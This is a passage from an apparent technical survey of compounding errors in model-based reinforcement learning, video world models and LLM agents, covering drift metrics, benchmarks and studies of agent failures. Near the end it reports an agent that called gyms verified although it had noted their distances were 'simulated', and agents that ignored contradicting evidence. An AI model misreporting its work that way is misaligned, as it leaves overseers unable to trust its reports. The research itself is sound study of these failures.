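AdaMVE makes a forecast at every horizon up to a maximum and averages them, with weights proportional to $e^{-C(s,h)/\tau}$. The weights fall as the error $C(s,h)$ rises, and $\tau$ controls how sharply. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of four rooms, where the model is perfect in three and completely wrong in the fourth. A learner with a fixed horizon failed because of the bad room. AdaMVE used short horizons there and long ones elsewhere, and it also outperformed a learner without a model.

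AdaMVE has to learn an extra function, whose accuracy is limited by the real data it is trained on. Averaging over horizons is also conservative, because the average horizon would be only half the maximum even if the model were perfect everywhere.

Another way to estimate error is to train an ensemble, which is several models fitted to the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce, so the spread indicates how reliable a rollout is. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to estimates of where the model is accurate.

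*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) took this much further with NEUBAY, a method that learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. NEUBAY trains 100 models and stops a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the training data. The only other limit is the length of the task. In 21 of 23 tasks of 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts reached at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

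Stopping rollouts sooner, at a level of disagreement that a tenth of the training data exceeded, reduced scores to near zero on 16 datasets. The shorter rollouts made the learner rely more on its value estimates, which were far too high. This is evidence against the rule that shorter rollouts are safer, but NEUBAY leaves out the penalties for unfamiliar actions that most methods of this kind use to keep such estimates down.

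The long rollouts depended on the model's design as well as on the cut-off. On one simulated robot, the predicted states diverged after about 10 steps unless Ni and colleagues used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network at every step. Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to 5 lowered the average score on 12 simulated walking and running tasks from 80 to 66.

Agreement within an ensemble doesn't prove that a prediction is right, since models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets that covered a narrow range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by how well the agent performed in the true environment. This is common in benchmarks but isn't possible when nobody can test the agent first.

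### Training for longer predictions

A model can also be trained directly on longer predictions. Ordinary training penalises only the one-step error. Benechehab and colleagues instead run the model forward several steps during training and penalise a weighted sum of the errors at each step. Training only on the two-step error made one-step predictions worse. Equal weights let the large errors at the end dominate, and weights that shrink exponentially with the horizon worked best. The resulting models explained considerably more of the variance at long horizons, especially with noisy data, and agents trained with them did as well as or better than agents trained with one-step models. The evidence comes from a single task, swinging up a pole on a cart. The method also requires tracing errors back through every repeated use of the model during training.

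A more radical remedy is to predict a later state in one pass, without feeding predictions back in. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) compares this with an ordinary rollout. The direct method has the tighter guarantee whenever its error at step $n$ is smaller than the rollout bound for $n$ steps, so it is appealing for systems in which errors multiply. However, more distant states are harder to predict, so the direct error may also grow with $n$. Direct prediction has no clear theoretical advantage for systems in which errors fade. Benechehab and colleagues say they don't plan with a model that predicts only the final state because it leaves out the rewards along the way.

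Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, avoid that problem by predicting all the states in a short chunk at once. They tested the method on 19 tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The chunk models' error rose with the horizon, but much more slowly than a one-step model's. Performance was best with chunks of 2 and 4 steps and worse at 5. When they swapped in a one-step model and kept the rest of the method, the walking score fell from 954 to 22. They attribute this mainly to unstable training, so the drop is weak evidence about drift.

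### Long tasks from short predictions

Predictions that reach only a short way ahead can still support much longer tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. It practised inside its own world model and never acted in the real game during training. It was then tested on finding diamonds in a new world within 60 minutes, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 attempts, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time.

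The world model's predictions stay consistent over only 9.6 seconds, the length of its context, while an attempt lasts an hour, 375 times as long. The agent can still act over the full hour because imagined rollouts start from recorded play, a value estimate stands in for rewards beyond the end of the rollout, and the agent sees the real screen at every step during the test. Hafner and colleagues also gave it a fixed sequence of prompts for the intermediate tasks, which helped with the overall plan. The diamond result therefore does not show that the model can predict an hour of play.

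No single figure describes how far current models can predict reliably. Song and colleagues used 3-step chunks in their main experiments, while NEUBAY's rollouts often ran for hundreds of steps on simpler simulated robots. These horizons are hard to compare because steps vary in length and tasks need different levels of accuracy. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges.

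These methods are an early precedent for limiting an agent's horizon. They limit how far the system relies on its own predictions before it returns to real data, but the task can be far longer. Janner and colleagues describe their method as separating the task horizon from the model horizon. Song and colleagues apply the same principle when the robot acts. Their policy proposes a whole chunk of actions, but the robot observes after each one, as in model predictive control.

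Researchers have often set the limit on rollout length by habit. In 2022, Lambert and colleagues noted that most work on model predictive control planned 20 to 30 steps ahead, with little testing of how accuracy changed with the horizon. AdaMVE and NEUBAY instead base the limit on estimated error, so rollouts can run longer where the model is more accurate.

The precedent applies only partly to an agent running a shop. In these simulated robot tasks, a recorded state is an accurate starting point, so returning to it removes the accumulated error. A shop agent's stock records may be wrong, and even an accurate count would not have reversed the café's purchase of 3,000 rubber gloves.

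## Measuring drift in video world models

Measuring drift in a video world model takes several tests, because a model can pass one and fail another badly. The model outputs only images, so an engineer can't directly compare predicted positions and speeds with recorded ones, as with a dynamics model. Two videos can also both look real while showing different worlds.

### Why generated video drifts

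Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, describe a model of the car-football game Rocket League that works in a fairly typical way:

1. An encoder compresses a short clip of real play into a series of small grids of numbers, which form the context.
2. The model takes the context and the players' key presses. It starts the next frame as random noise and removes the noise in several steps, a process called diffusion.
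3. A decoder turns the result into images.
4. The new frame joins the context, the oldest one drops out, and the process repeats.

Write $x^k$ for frame $k$, $c^k$ for the action at that frame and $K$ for the number of frames in the context. Each new frame is then a draw from

$$p(x^k \mid x^{k-K},\dots,x^{k-1},\; c^{k-K},\dots,c^k).$$

The player acts in a closed loop, seeing each frame before pressing the next key, but the model runs open loop because no new footage of a real match enters its context.

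The standard training method, teacher forcing, always gives the model real frames as history. In use, the model predicts from its own slightly flawed frames, so errors compound as in Kääriäinen's sequence-prediction example.

The errors also tend to go in the same direction, so they add up instead of partly cancelling as random errors would. *LongForcing* (2026) compressed 20 videos from one model and found that the average values drifted in a consistent direction across all of them, while the pictures became over-saturated. In *SurgVista*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise all moved steadily away from those of real footage in long rollouts of surgery.

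### Three failures that need separate tests

Falling image quality is the easiest failure to see. A common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of a set of generated images are from those of a set of real ones, so lower is better. Quality can collapse in the middle of a video and then recover, so comparing only the beginning and end can miss the failure. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks quality in a window that slides along the video.

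A model can also produce excellent pictures that don't reflect the actions it was given. In surgical video, for example, an instrument may press on tissue that doesn't move. Xu and colleagues estimate the camera's motion from the generated video, infer which key would have caused it, and compare that with the key the user pressed. They do this for every four frames because a model can fail to respond to one key press, overshoot on the next, and still end up close to the right path.

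Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of nine controls a player was pressing from 0.4 seconds of video. They divided the classifier's precision on generated video by its precision on real video that had only passed through the encoder and decoder. The ratio was 0.91 for one version of their model and 0.61 and 0.49 for two versions that predict pixels directly. The ratio also kept rising in training long after image quality had levelled off, so good image quality is weak evidence that a model follows its controls.

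Lost state is the failure that matters most to a shop. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models as simulators, explains that if a user moves a crate, turns the camera away and turns back, the crate may be back in its old place. The model has no variable that stores the crate's position, so it has to infer the position from its memory of recent frames. In the single-player version of MIRA, a car that stayed off-screen for longer than the context window had often vanished when the camera returned.

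Some newer systems store state outside the recent frames, for example by placing observations on a persistent 3D map, where stored points don't fade as the video gets longer. The map grows with the scene, though, and needs updating whenever something moves. One system, WorldCraft, records a moved object's path in fixed world coordinates, so the object can reappear in its new position.

Testing memory is harder than it sounds. If the camera hasn't really returned to the same spot, a different picture proves nothing. If it never left, the picture will match even in a model without memory. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongWM-Bench*, tested 12 interactive models on 300 tasks of 60 to 180 seconds, half of which return to an earlier view. These are some of their scores, out of 100:

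| Model | Image quality | Turns as commanded | Memory on return | Ongoing processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra 2.0 | 67 | 96 | 80 | 13 |
| Cosmos 3 | 66 | 24 | 79 | 11 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 65 | 96 | 39 | 1 |
| HappyOyster | 64 | 93 | 63 | 22 |
| DreamX-World | 63 | 90 | 69 | 36 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 60 | 88 | 46 | 14 |

The models have similar image quality but differ widely in the other columns. Cosmos 3 and Lyra 2.0 have nearly the same memory score, but Cosmos 3 carried out only about a quarter of the commanded turns, which probably made the memory test easier. The last column measures whether processes such as flowing water or melting ice continue sensibly. DreamX-World scored 36, the best of all 12 models.

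### First drift time

A natural way to summarise a long run is the moment it first goes wrong. *LongForcing* defines a detector $g_t$, which rates the video up to step $t$ between 0 and 1, and a threshold $\gamma$. The first drift time is

$$\tau = \min\{t \ge 1 : g_t > \gamma\}.$$

If a test is extended from $H_1$ to $H_2$ steps, the extra failures it can reveal have probability

$$P(\tau \le H_2) - P(\tau \le H_1) = P(H_1 < \tau \le H_2).$$

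Running more short tests doesn't reveal them. Suppose a model never drifts in the first 10 seconds but drifts within a minute in 40% of runs. A thousand 10-second clips will find nothing wrong, whereas ten one-minute runs would miss the problem only 0.6% of the time. (An agent's hazard rate describes first failures in the same way.)

Cutting a long video into short pieces doesn't solve the problem either. Imagine three-frame videos in which a lamp is off (0) or on (1). One model produces 000, 011, 101 and 110 with equal probability, and another produces 001, 010, 100 and 111 with equal probability. Every pair of neighbouring frames has the same probabilities under both models, yet the two never produce the same video. Real models are unlikely to differ so neatly, but lost state causes a similar problem, since every few seconds of video look right even though a door that was open a minute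 ago is now shut.

*LongForcing* also compared two versions of a text-to-video model, one trained on rollouts of about 5 seconds and the other on rollouts of about 20 seconds. They scored 84.4 and 84.6 out of 100, respectively, on a standard test with 5-second clips, but after 59 seconds their average drift scores were 67 and 32, where lower is better. Twenty people compared the two versions in text-to-video and interactive examples, and preferred the one trained on longer rollouts in 72% of judgements.

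The drift score measures how far a video has deteriorated since its first five seconds. Half of it comes from a model of human visual preferences, and half from signs of damage such as over-saturated colour. It can't detect a lost crate, and a video that froze on a good frame would score very well. Any first drift time based on such a detector misses the same errors and also depends on the chosen threshold.

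### Training on imperfect history

The main remedies change the history that a model gets in training. Teacher forcing adds noise $\epsilon^k$ to a real frame and trains the model to predict that noise from the noisy frame $x^k_t$, the noise level $t$, the actions $c$ and a history $h$, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k \left\lVert \epsilon^k - \epsilon_\theta(x^k_t, h, t, c)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $h$ consists of clean real frames.

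Diffusion Forcing keeps this loss but adds a random amount of noise to each frame of $h$, so the model learns to generate a good frame from an unreliable history. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on models trained with 4-second clips. At 4 seconds, FID was 10.7 with Diffusion Forcing and 32.5 with teacher forcing. Over a five-minute rollout, FID stayed low and flat with Diffusion Forcing and was about ten times higher with teacher forcing.

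Noise only approximates the errors a model makes, and it doesn't always work so well. In *LIVE* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model trained with Diffusion Forcing on video tours of houses deteriorated badly after 64 frames. Part of the difference may be that a house tour keeps revealing new rooms, while a Rocket League match stays in one arena. MIRA's encoder also helped. When Hu and colleagues replaced the encoder's pretrained component with one trained from scratch, drift over five minutes was 1.7 times as large.

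Self Forcing trains on the model's real errors:

1. The model, called the student, generates a clip of a few seconds from its own earlier frames.
2. A pretrained teacher model, which can use the whole clip at once, evaluates it.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its clips as a group become more like the teacher's.

This resembles DAgger in that the learner gets guidance on states it has reached itself, but the guidance stops at the end of the training rollout. In the *LongForcing* comparison, Self Forcing scored 83.7 on 5-second clips and 81.5 on a 30-second version of the test.

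The ABot-World team's *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU* (July 2026) introduced LongForcing, which extends the same idea to rollouts of about 20 seconds, using a teacher trained on equally long clips. In one-minute interactive tests, increasing the training rollouts from 5 to 20 seconds raised the share of exactly correct actions from 43% to 85%. But 10-second rollouts gave a worse overall action score than 5-second ones, perhaps because each length had a separately trained teacher. The interactive model's drift score fell only from 65 to 49, a much smaller improvement than for text-to-video.

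Huang and colleagues wanted to train on the model's own errors without a teacher. The difficulty is that a rollout has no single right answer: a generated room may be perfectly plausible and still differ from the recorded one. Their method, LIVE, gets around this by asking the model to find its way back to real footage:

1. Take a real clip of 32 frames and keep only the first $p$.
2. Let the model generate the rest.
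3. Reverse the order of the generated frames and of the camera movements, and add random noise to the frames.
4. Train the model to recover the original $p$ frames from this reversed history, using the loss above.
5. Lower $p$ gradually, so that the history contains more and more of the model's own frames.

After the reversal, the frame nearest the target is the least damaged. The noise in step 3 prevents the model from relying on that frame and ignoring the rest.

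### Does LIVE bound the error?

Huang and colleagues claim that LIVE bounds accumulated error. On the house tours, its FID stayed at about 10 for rollouts of 32, 64, 128 and 200 frames, while FID rose sharply for all the rival methods they tested. The comparison didn't include Self Forcing or other methods that use a teacher.

Another of their measures shows the error growing. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares each generated frame with the real one pixel by pixel, and a higher value means a closer match:

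| Training method | First 64 frames | First 128 | First 200 | 256 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Forcing | 16.6 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| LIVE | 18.1 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.9 |

LIVE was better at every length, but its PSNR fell by 4.2 decibels, which means its squared error grew by a factor of about 2.6. For Diffusion Forcing, the factor was about 3.2. PSNR measures how closely the frames match this particular house, while FID measures whether they look like the inside of a house in general. Some of the fall in PSNR is unavoidable because a model has no information about what is behind a closed door. Still, a planner that needs accurate predictions of the actual room can't rely on the flat FID curve.

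The argument for the bound is also informal. The starting frames are easier to recover from a rollout that has degraded less, so training rewards rollouts that degrade less. This doesn't prove the bound, because a distorted frame could still contain enough information to recover the start. A curve that is flat for 200 frames also can't rule out a first drift time of 2,000.

*LongForcing* does prove a bound, though a limited one. Let $L$ measure how far the student's distribution of whole rollouts departs from the teacher's (as relative entropy). Then, within the training horizon $H$,

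$$P_{\text{student}}(\tau \le H) \le P_{\text{teacher}}(\tau \le H) + \sqrt{L/2}.$$

If the teacher drifts in 5% of runs and $L = 0.02$, the student drifts in at most 15%. This implies nothing about later steps unless the model can also recover. If it can, and some further conditions hold, the long-run share of bad video has an upper bound of the same form as in Miranda's two-state model of text generation. The paper doesn't show that its trained models meet those conditions. Recovery did occur in MIRA, where one player's view occasionally turned to noise and then returned to a picture consistent with the other three.

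Wang, Deng and colleagues surveyed 200 papers, collected up to the end of June 2026, and found no analysis of worst-case bounds on drift.

### How long current models stay consistent

Some demonstrations last an hour or more. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) shows a 60-minute session with LingBot-World v2 and reports no visible loss of quality. *LongForcing* includes snapshots from runs of up to 24 hours. Hu and colleagues measured MIRA's image quality over five minutes and found it steady, and they observed the model running for hours without collapse.

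These runs mainly show that the picture can stay intact. In one MIRA rollout, the match clock should have counted down five seconds, but it read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. In a ten-minute side-by-side comparison, *LongForcing* found over-saturated colours, repetitive textures and changing characters in videos from LingBot-World v2. A rival chose those examples, but the hour-long session was also a selected example.

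In one-minute tests with a character in view, *LongForcing* rated runs as controllable 97% of the time for HappyOyster, 88% for its own model, 80% for Genie 3 and 40% for LingBot-World v2. Yet on *LongWM-Bench*, LingBot-World v2 moved in the right direction for 85% of movement commands, the second-best result among the models scored. The two tests measure different things, so both results may be right, but each alone would give a buyer a very different impression of the model.

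Wang, Deng and colleagues say that drift has no standard measure. Papers describe models as stable for a minute or for 40 seconds without agreeing on what counts as stable. They also found little evidence on whether a model produces the same rollout twice from the same inputs. Without that evidence, a tester can't tell whether a better result comes from an improved model or from chance. Only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a user query the state of objects while the model is running. A conventional simulator can report an object's position, but with most video models someone has to judge it from the picture.

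The best models of late 2026 can generate convincing video for minutes and sometimes for hours, but they keep track of what is in the world for much less time, and less reliably. Xu and colleagues tested more than ten models for 10 to 60 seconds and found that memory deteriorated faster than image quality or control, and that no model was reliable on all counts.

### Testing robots inside a video model

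A video model can still be useful if it gets some details wrong. Robotics researchers use video models to estimate how well a control policy would perform before trying it on a real robot. The policy chooses an action based on the generated frame, the video model produces the next frames, and at the end another AI model judges whether the robot completed the task. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures how good such a test is by the correlation between simulated and real success rates across policies.

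This correlation can be high. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong one, based on more than 1,000 real trials. *ProWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two rival video models. But a high correlation doesn't make the success rates themselves correct. The line that *ProWorld* fitted to its results is

$$\text{simulated success} = 0.82 \times \text{real success} + 10.5,$$

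with both in percentage points. A policy that always fails on the real robot would appear to succeed about one time in ten. Before the researchers added examples of failure to the training data, the figure was 18%, although the correlation was already 0.93.

*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks looked easier than they really were in both video models it tested. Part of the error can come from the judge. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its judge on 48 recordings of real robots, half of them failures. The judge made six mistakes, all of them failures scored as successes.

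*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that the direction of a video model's error depends on how similar the policy is to those in the training data. The study compared an early version of the video model WorldGym with a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. The policy that had supplied some of the training data had a lower success rate in the video model than in the simulator. When random noise was added to its actions, its success rate fell to 9% in the simulator but was 50% in the video model. The video model still ranked three levels of noise in the right order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that even the ranking may be wrong for a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model, as planners do with learned dynamics models.

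The results of Quevedo and colleagues also give some indication of whether the match weakens with horizon:

| Group of tasks | Success in the simulator | Success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| Object | 72% | 56% |
| Goal | 56% | 28% |
| Long | 47% | 16% |

The gap was largest for the long tasks, where the success rate in the video model was only a third of the true rate. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the uncertainties are around 10 percentage points or more and the long tasks are also harder in other ways. A better test would run the same policies on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Until someone does that, a good match on 20-second runs is little evidence of how a robot would do over an hour.

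## Checking whether an LLM agent's beliefs still match its environment

To check whether an LLM agent's beliefs about the shop are still correct, an engineer has to infer those beliefs from its log, the record of everything it read, wrote and did. The agent doesn't generate frames in which its errors would be visible, as a video model does.

### Reconstructing the belief behind a log

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compare an agent's picture of its environment with the true state at every step. (The paper came out in September 2026, ahead of a conference.) The procedure works wherever someone can look up the true state:

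1. Before looking at any results, choose the parts of the environment that matter for the task. Give each part a weight and decide how to measure a difference in it.
2. After every step, infer from the log what the agent takes each part to be.
3. Get the true value of each part from an independent source, such as the simulator's own records.
4. Combine the differences into a single error and plot it against the step number.

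Write $z_t^{(k)}$ for the agent's version of part $k$ at step $t$, $z_t^{\star(k)}$ for the true version, and $\omega_k$ for the weight of that part, with the weights adding up to 1. The error is

$$e_t = \sqrt{\sum_k \omega_k \left\lVert z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{\star(k)}\right\rVert^2}$$

and the fidelity is $F_t = 1 - e_t$.

Suppose that, according to a shop agent's log, a shelf with room for 100 bags of coffee holds 40, today's delivery has arrived, and the account holds $300. In fact the shelf holds 16 bags and the delivery is late, but the account does hold $300. The differences are 0.24 for the coffee, 1 for the delivery and 0 for the account. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is about 0.57 and the fidelity about 0.43. Nearly all of the error comes from the delivery, because the differences are squared, which gives large ones more influence.

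Song and Cai's error measure has up to seven parts: progress on the task, beliefs about the environment, compliance with rules, unresolved uncertainty, accumulated tool errors, memory, and the next planned step. They leave out any part that can't be observed in a given benchmark. The measure includes bad plans and broken rules as well as wrong beliefs, so an engineer interested only in beliefs should plot the parts separately.

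Inferring what the agent believes is the least certain part of the procedure. A shop agent that hasn't mentioned napkins for a month may still have the right napkin count in its notes or may have lost it. An engineer could ask the agent, but the question might prompt it to count them. It is safer to ask a copy of the run and let the original continue undisturbed.

### Valid actions from a wrong picture

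An agent's actions can all look fine while its picture of the task is badly wrong. Song and Cai measure this by setting $L_t = 1$ if the action at step $t$ is valid given what has happened so far, and $L_t = 0$ if it isn't. The gap between local validity and global accuracy is

$$\Delta_t = L_t - F_t.$$

For a valid action, the gap is the error $e_t$. In the shop example, an order for more coffee would be valid, and the gap would be 0.57.

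They measured this gap on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching and using tools. The gap was largest (0.857) at steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. Since $L_t$ can't exceed 1, average fidelity at those steps was at most 0.143. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent handles bookings under a company's rules, the gap was between 0.62 and 0.68.

The GAIA figure probably overstates how wrong the agents were. Song and Cai derive the true state for GAIA from the benchmark's final answer, and a conclusion reached halfway through a task may be far from that answer only because the work isn't finished. The airline figures are better evidence because they are based on τ-bench's own reference data.

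*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent's beliefs stopped matching its environment. The agent, running on GPT-5, had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, and each command ran normally. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

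Checking only that each command runs, or that each order has the right format, would have missed this mistake for 21 steps. Such checks do catch some wrong beliefs. For example, the AutoVend simulator rejected Kimi K3's 49 restocking instructions because the units didn't exist. But a shop agent that wrongly believes it is out of napkins can order thousands more without anything rejecting the order.

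### Errors that come in bursts

LeCun's argument about language models assumed that errors are independent. Song and Cai tested this on τ-bench's retail tasks by comparing the agents' errors with random errors that occurred equally often. The random errors formed fewer long bursts than the agents' errors. A statistical model that switches between a good state and a bad state, and tends to stay in its current one, matched the bursts better. Rewording or reformatting the tasks made little difference to the pattern of bursts. In a controlled puzzle, Song and Cai also fitted an exponent that would be 0 for independent errors and 2 for a random walk, in which every error adds to the last. The fitted exponent was between 1.38 and 1.52 at all the horizons they tested.

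A burst of errors can be a single uncorrected mistake that persists, so bursts don't prove that one mistake causes another. If an agent miscounts the napkins on Monday and nobody corrects the count, its error stays above zero on Tuesday and Wednesday even if it makes no new mistake. Song and Cai acknowledge that such persistence explains part of what they found.

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment that separates new mistakes from old ones. They gave a model a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice.

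All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had to answer without reasoning first, its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models may have declined because the growing text itself confused them, or because they were copying a pattern of mistakes in their own earlier answers.

To tell these explanations apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no mistakes, the largest models they tested this way (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long text better but were no better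 at ignoring their own errors.

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the existing text, and that each turn starts fairly fresh because the software deletes their earlier reasoning. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

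The evidence that thinking cures self-conditioning therefore comes from one family of models on one artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and others, but they measured only how many additions each model could do in a single turn (2,176 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet), not how a model's own past mistakes affect its later answers.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Asking models to recheck their total at every turn helped some models at first, but it used up the context window sooner, and the thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but mainly because keeping a running total doesn't require older ones. This would hurt an agent that needs older information, such as a shop agent that has to keep track of last week's orders.

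Sinha and colleagues informally read failed runs from more realistic benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping benchmark, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They caution that people can often disagree about which steps in these tasks are mistakes. An agent can also repeat a failed action for reasons other than the earlier failure.

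### How far a wrong belief spreads

A wrong belief does more damage if later steps depend on it. Song and Cai varied this dependency depth in their puzzle and measured how far small differences grew:

| Dependency depth | Average divergence | Steps until it levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 1.88 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 10.3 |

Increasing the depth from 1 to 2 raised the divergence about sixteenfold, but further increases barely changed it. At depth 2 and beyond, a power law fitted the growth better than an exponential in at least two thirds of cases. However, the growth stopped within a dozen steps, which leaves little data for telling the two curves apart. The difference matters for long tasks because a power law eventually grows more slowly than an exponential.

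The levelling-off is less reassuring than it seems, because the agent may have stopped getting more wrong only once it was already wrong about most things. A finite puzzle contains only so many facts to be wrong about, just as two robots on a small grid can only be so far apart. Even after an error stops growing, the harm it causes can keep increasing. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the storeroom is empty can place another order every day.

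The largest burst of errors also grew from 7 to 490 as Song and Cai lengthened the puzzle. They define a burst's size as the sum of the errors over consecutive steps where the error is above a threshold.

An engineer can't yet rely on warning signs such as stress on the agent to predict a burst of errors and decide when to check. When Song and Cai deliberately put the agents under stress, a run that collapsed had experienced more stress than a run that didn't in 97.9% of comparisons. For stress that arose naturally in the retail tasks, the corresponding figure for predicting later errors was 61.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Task difficulty predicted errors about as well as this natural stress did.

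### Early faults and late symptoms

When to check an agent depends partly on when its first serious mistake tends to occur. Wang and colleagues, whose breakdown of first errors appears earlier, identified the first fault that led to the final failure in each of 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures by teams of agents, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. The visible symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the fault, but in one case it took 126 steps.

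Zhao and colleagues found similar timing in a much larger sample. They collected 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, using seven models and three scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). In the 1,184 runs that failed, they placed the decisive error at a median of step 7, the last point from which the run might have recovered at step 12, and the first sign of trouble at step 16. These runs had a median length of 27 steps.

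There was often less time for a rescue than one might infer from these medians. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was only one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Whether a run counts as "recoverable" here depends on what the agent went on to do, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a person could have rescued the run later.

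Faults look early partly because most failing agents keep going. Only 18% of the failed coding runs ended soon after the point of no return, and the extra steps in the rest make the fault look earlier as a share of the run. Looking for the first fault also favours early ones, because the first of several randomly placed faults tends to fall near the beginning. But runs would need three or four such faults each to bring the median position down to 18% of the run, and Wang and colleagues found a second independent fault in only 34 of their 95 runs. Faults therefore probably do arrive early, at least in tasks of this kind.

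The labels are uncertain. Wang and colleagues used Claude to label the first fault in each of the 88 Who&When runs, then compared its labels with existing human labels of the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. Claude's label was earlier than the human one in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is expected because the first fault and the decisive mistake may not be the same event.

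Human labels are also imperfect. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked errors in 50 failed runs and reached an agreement of 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators in the coding study agreed much more, at 0.78 to 0.94, but they all started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar.

Automated labelling also tends to place errors too late in a run. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that found only 19% to 26% of decisive errors in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57% of those around the middle. When the tool chose the wrong step, it chose one after the true error 81% of the time. If Claude had the same tendency, the true faults occurred even earlier than the 18% mark.

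### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on as before. In one of the 60 runs, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

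The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" shows what this looks like in practice. It came to believe that the real Alex had received its question, which it had in fact sent to someone else. According to Wang and colleagues, two of its observations showed evidence of the problem. The agent acted on neither and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply that couldn't come. Each decision to wait was reasonable if Alex really had the question. (This run illustrates their method and isn't one of the 95.)

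Noticing a problem didn't solve it either. In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or tool flagged a deviation, and in 34 there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent soon got stuck again.

In the coding study, about three quarters of both the successful and the failed runs received visible error signals. But 92% of the successful runs responded to at least one before it was too late, compared with 37% of the failed ones. This doesn't prove that responding causes success, since easier tasks may produce clearer signals and leave more time to act on them.

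The most common cause of decisive errors in the coding study, at 31%, was a false premise that the agent never checked. In one run, an agent got the message that `sudo` was not found, which only meant that the program wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and created it somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues attributed 58% of decisive errors to misusing or failing to check available information, and 33% to lack of knowledge or skill.

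### Which checks would have reached the faults

For each failed run, Wang and colleagues also judged which kinds of check could have seen the fault and acted on the part of the system it affected:

| Check | Runs it could have reached, of 95 | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Comparing beliefs with the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
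| Rule for ending a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |

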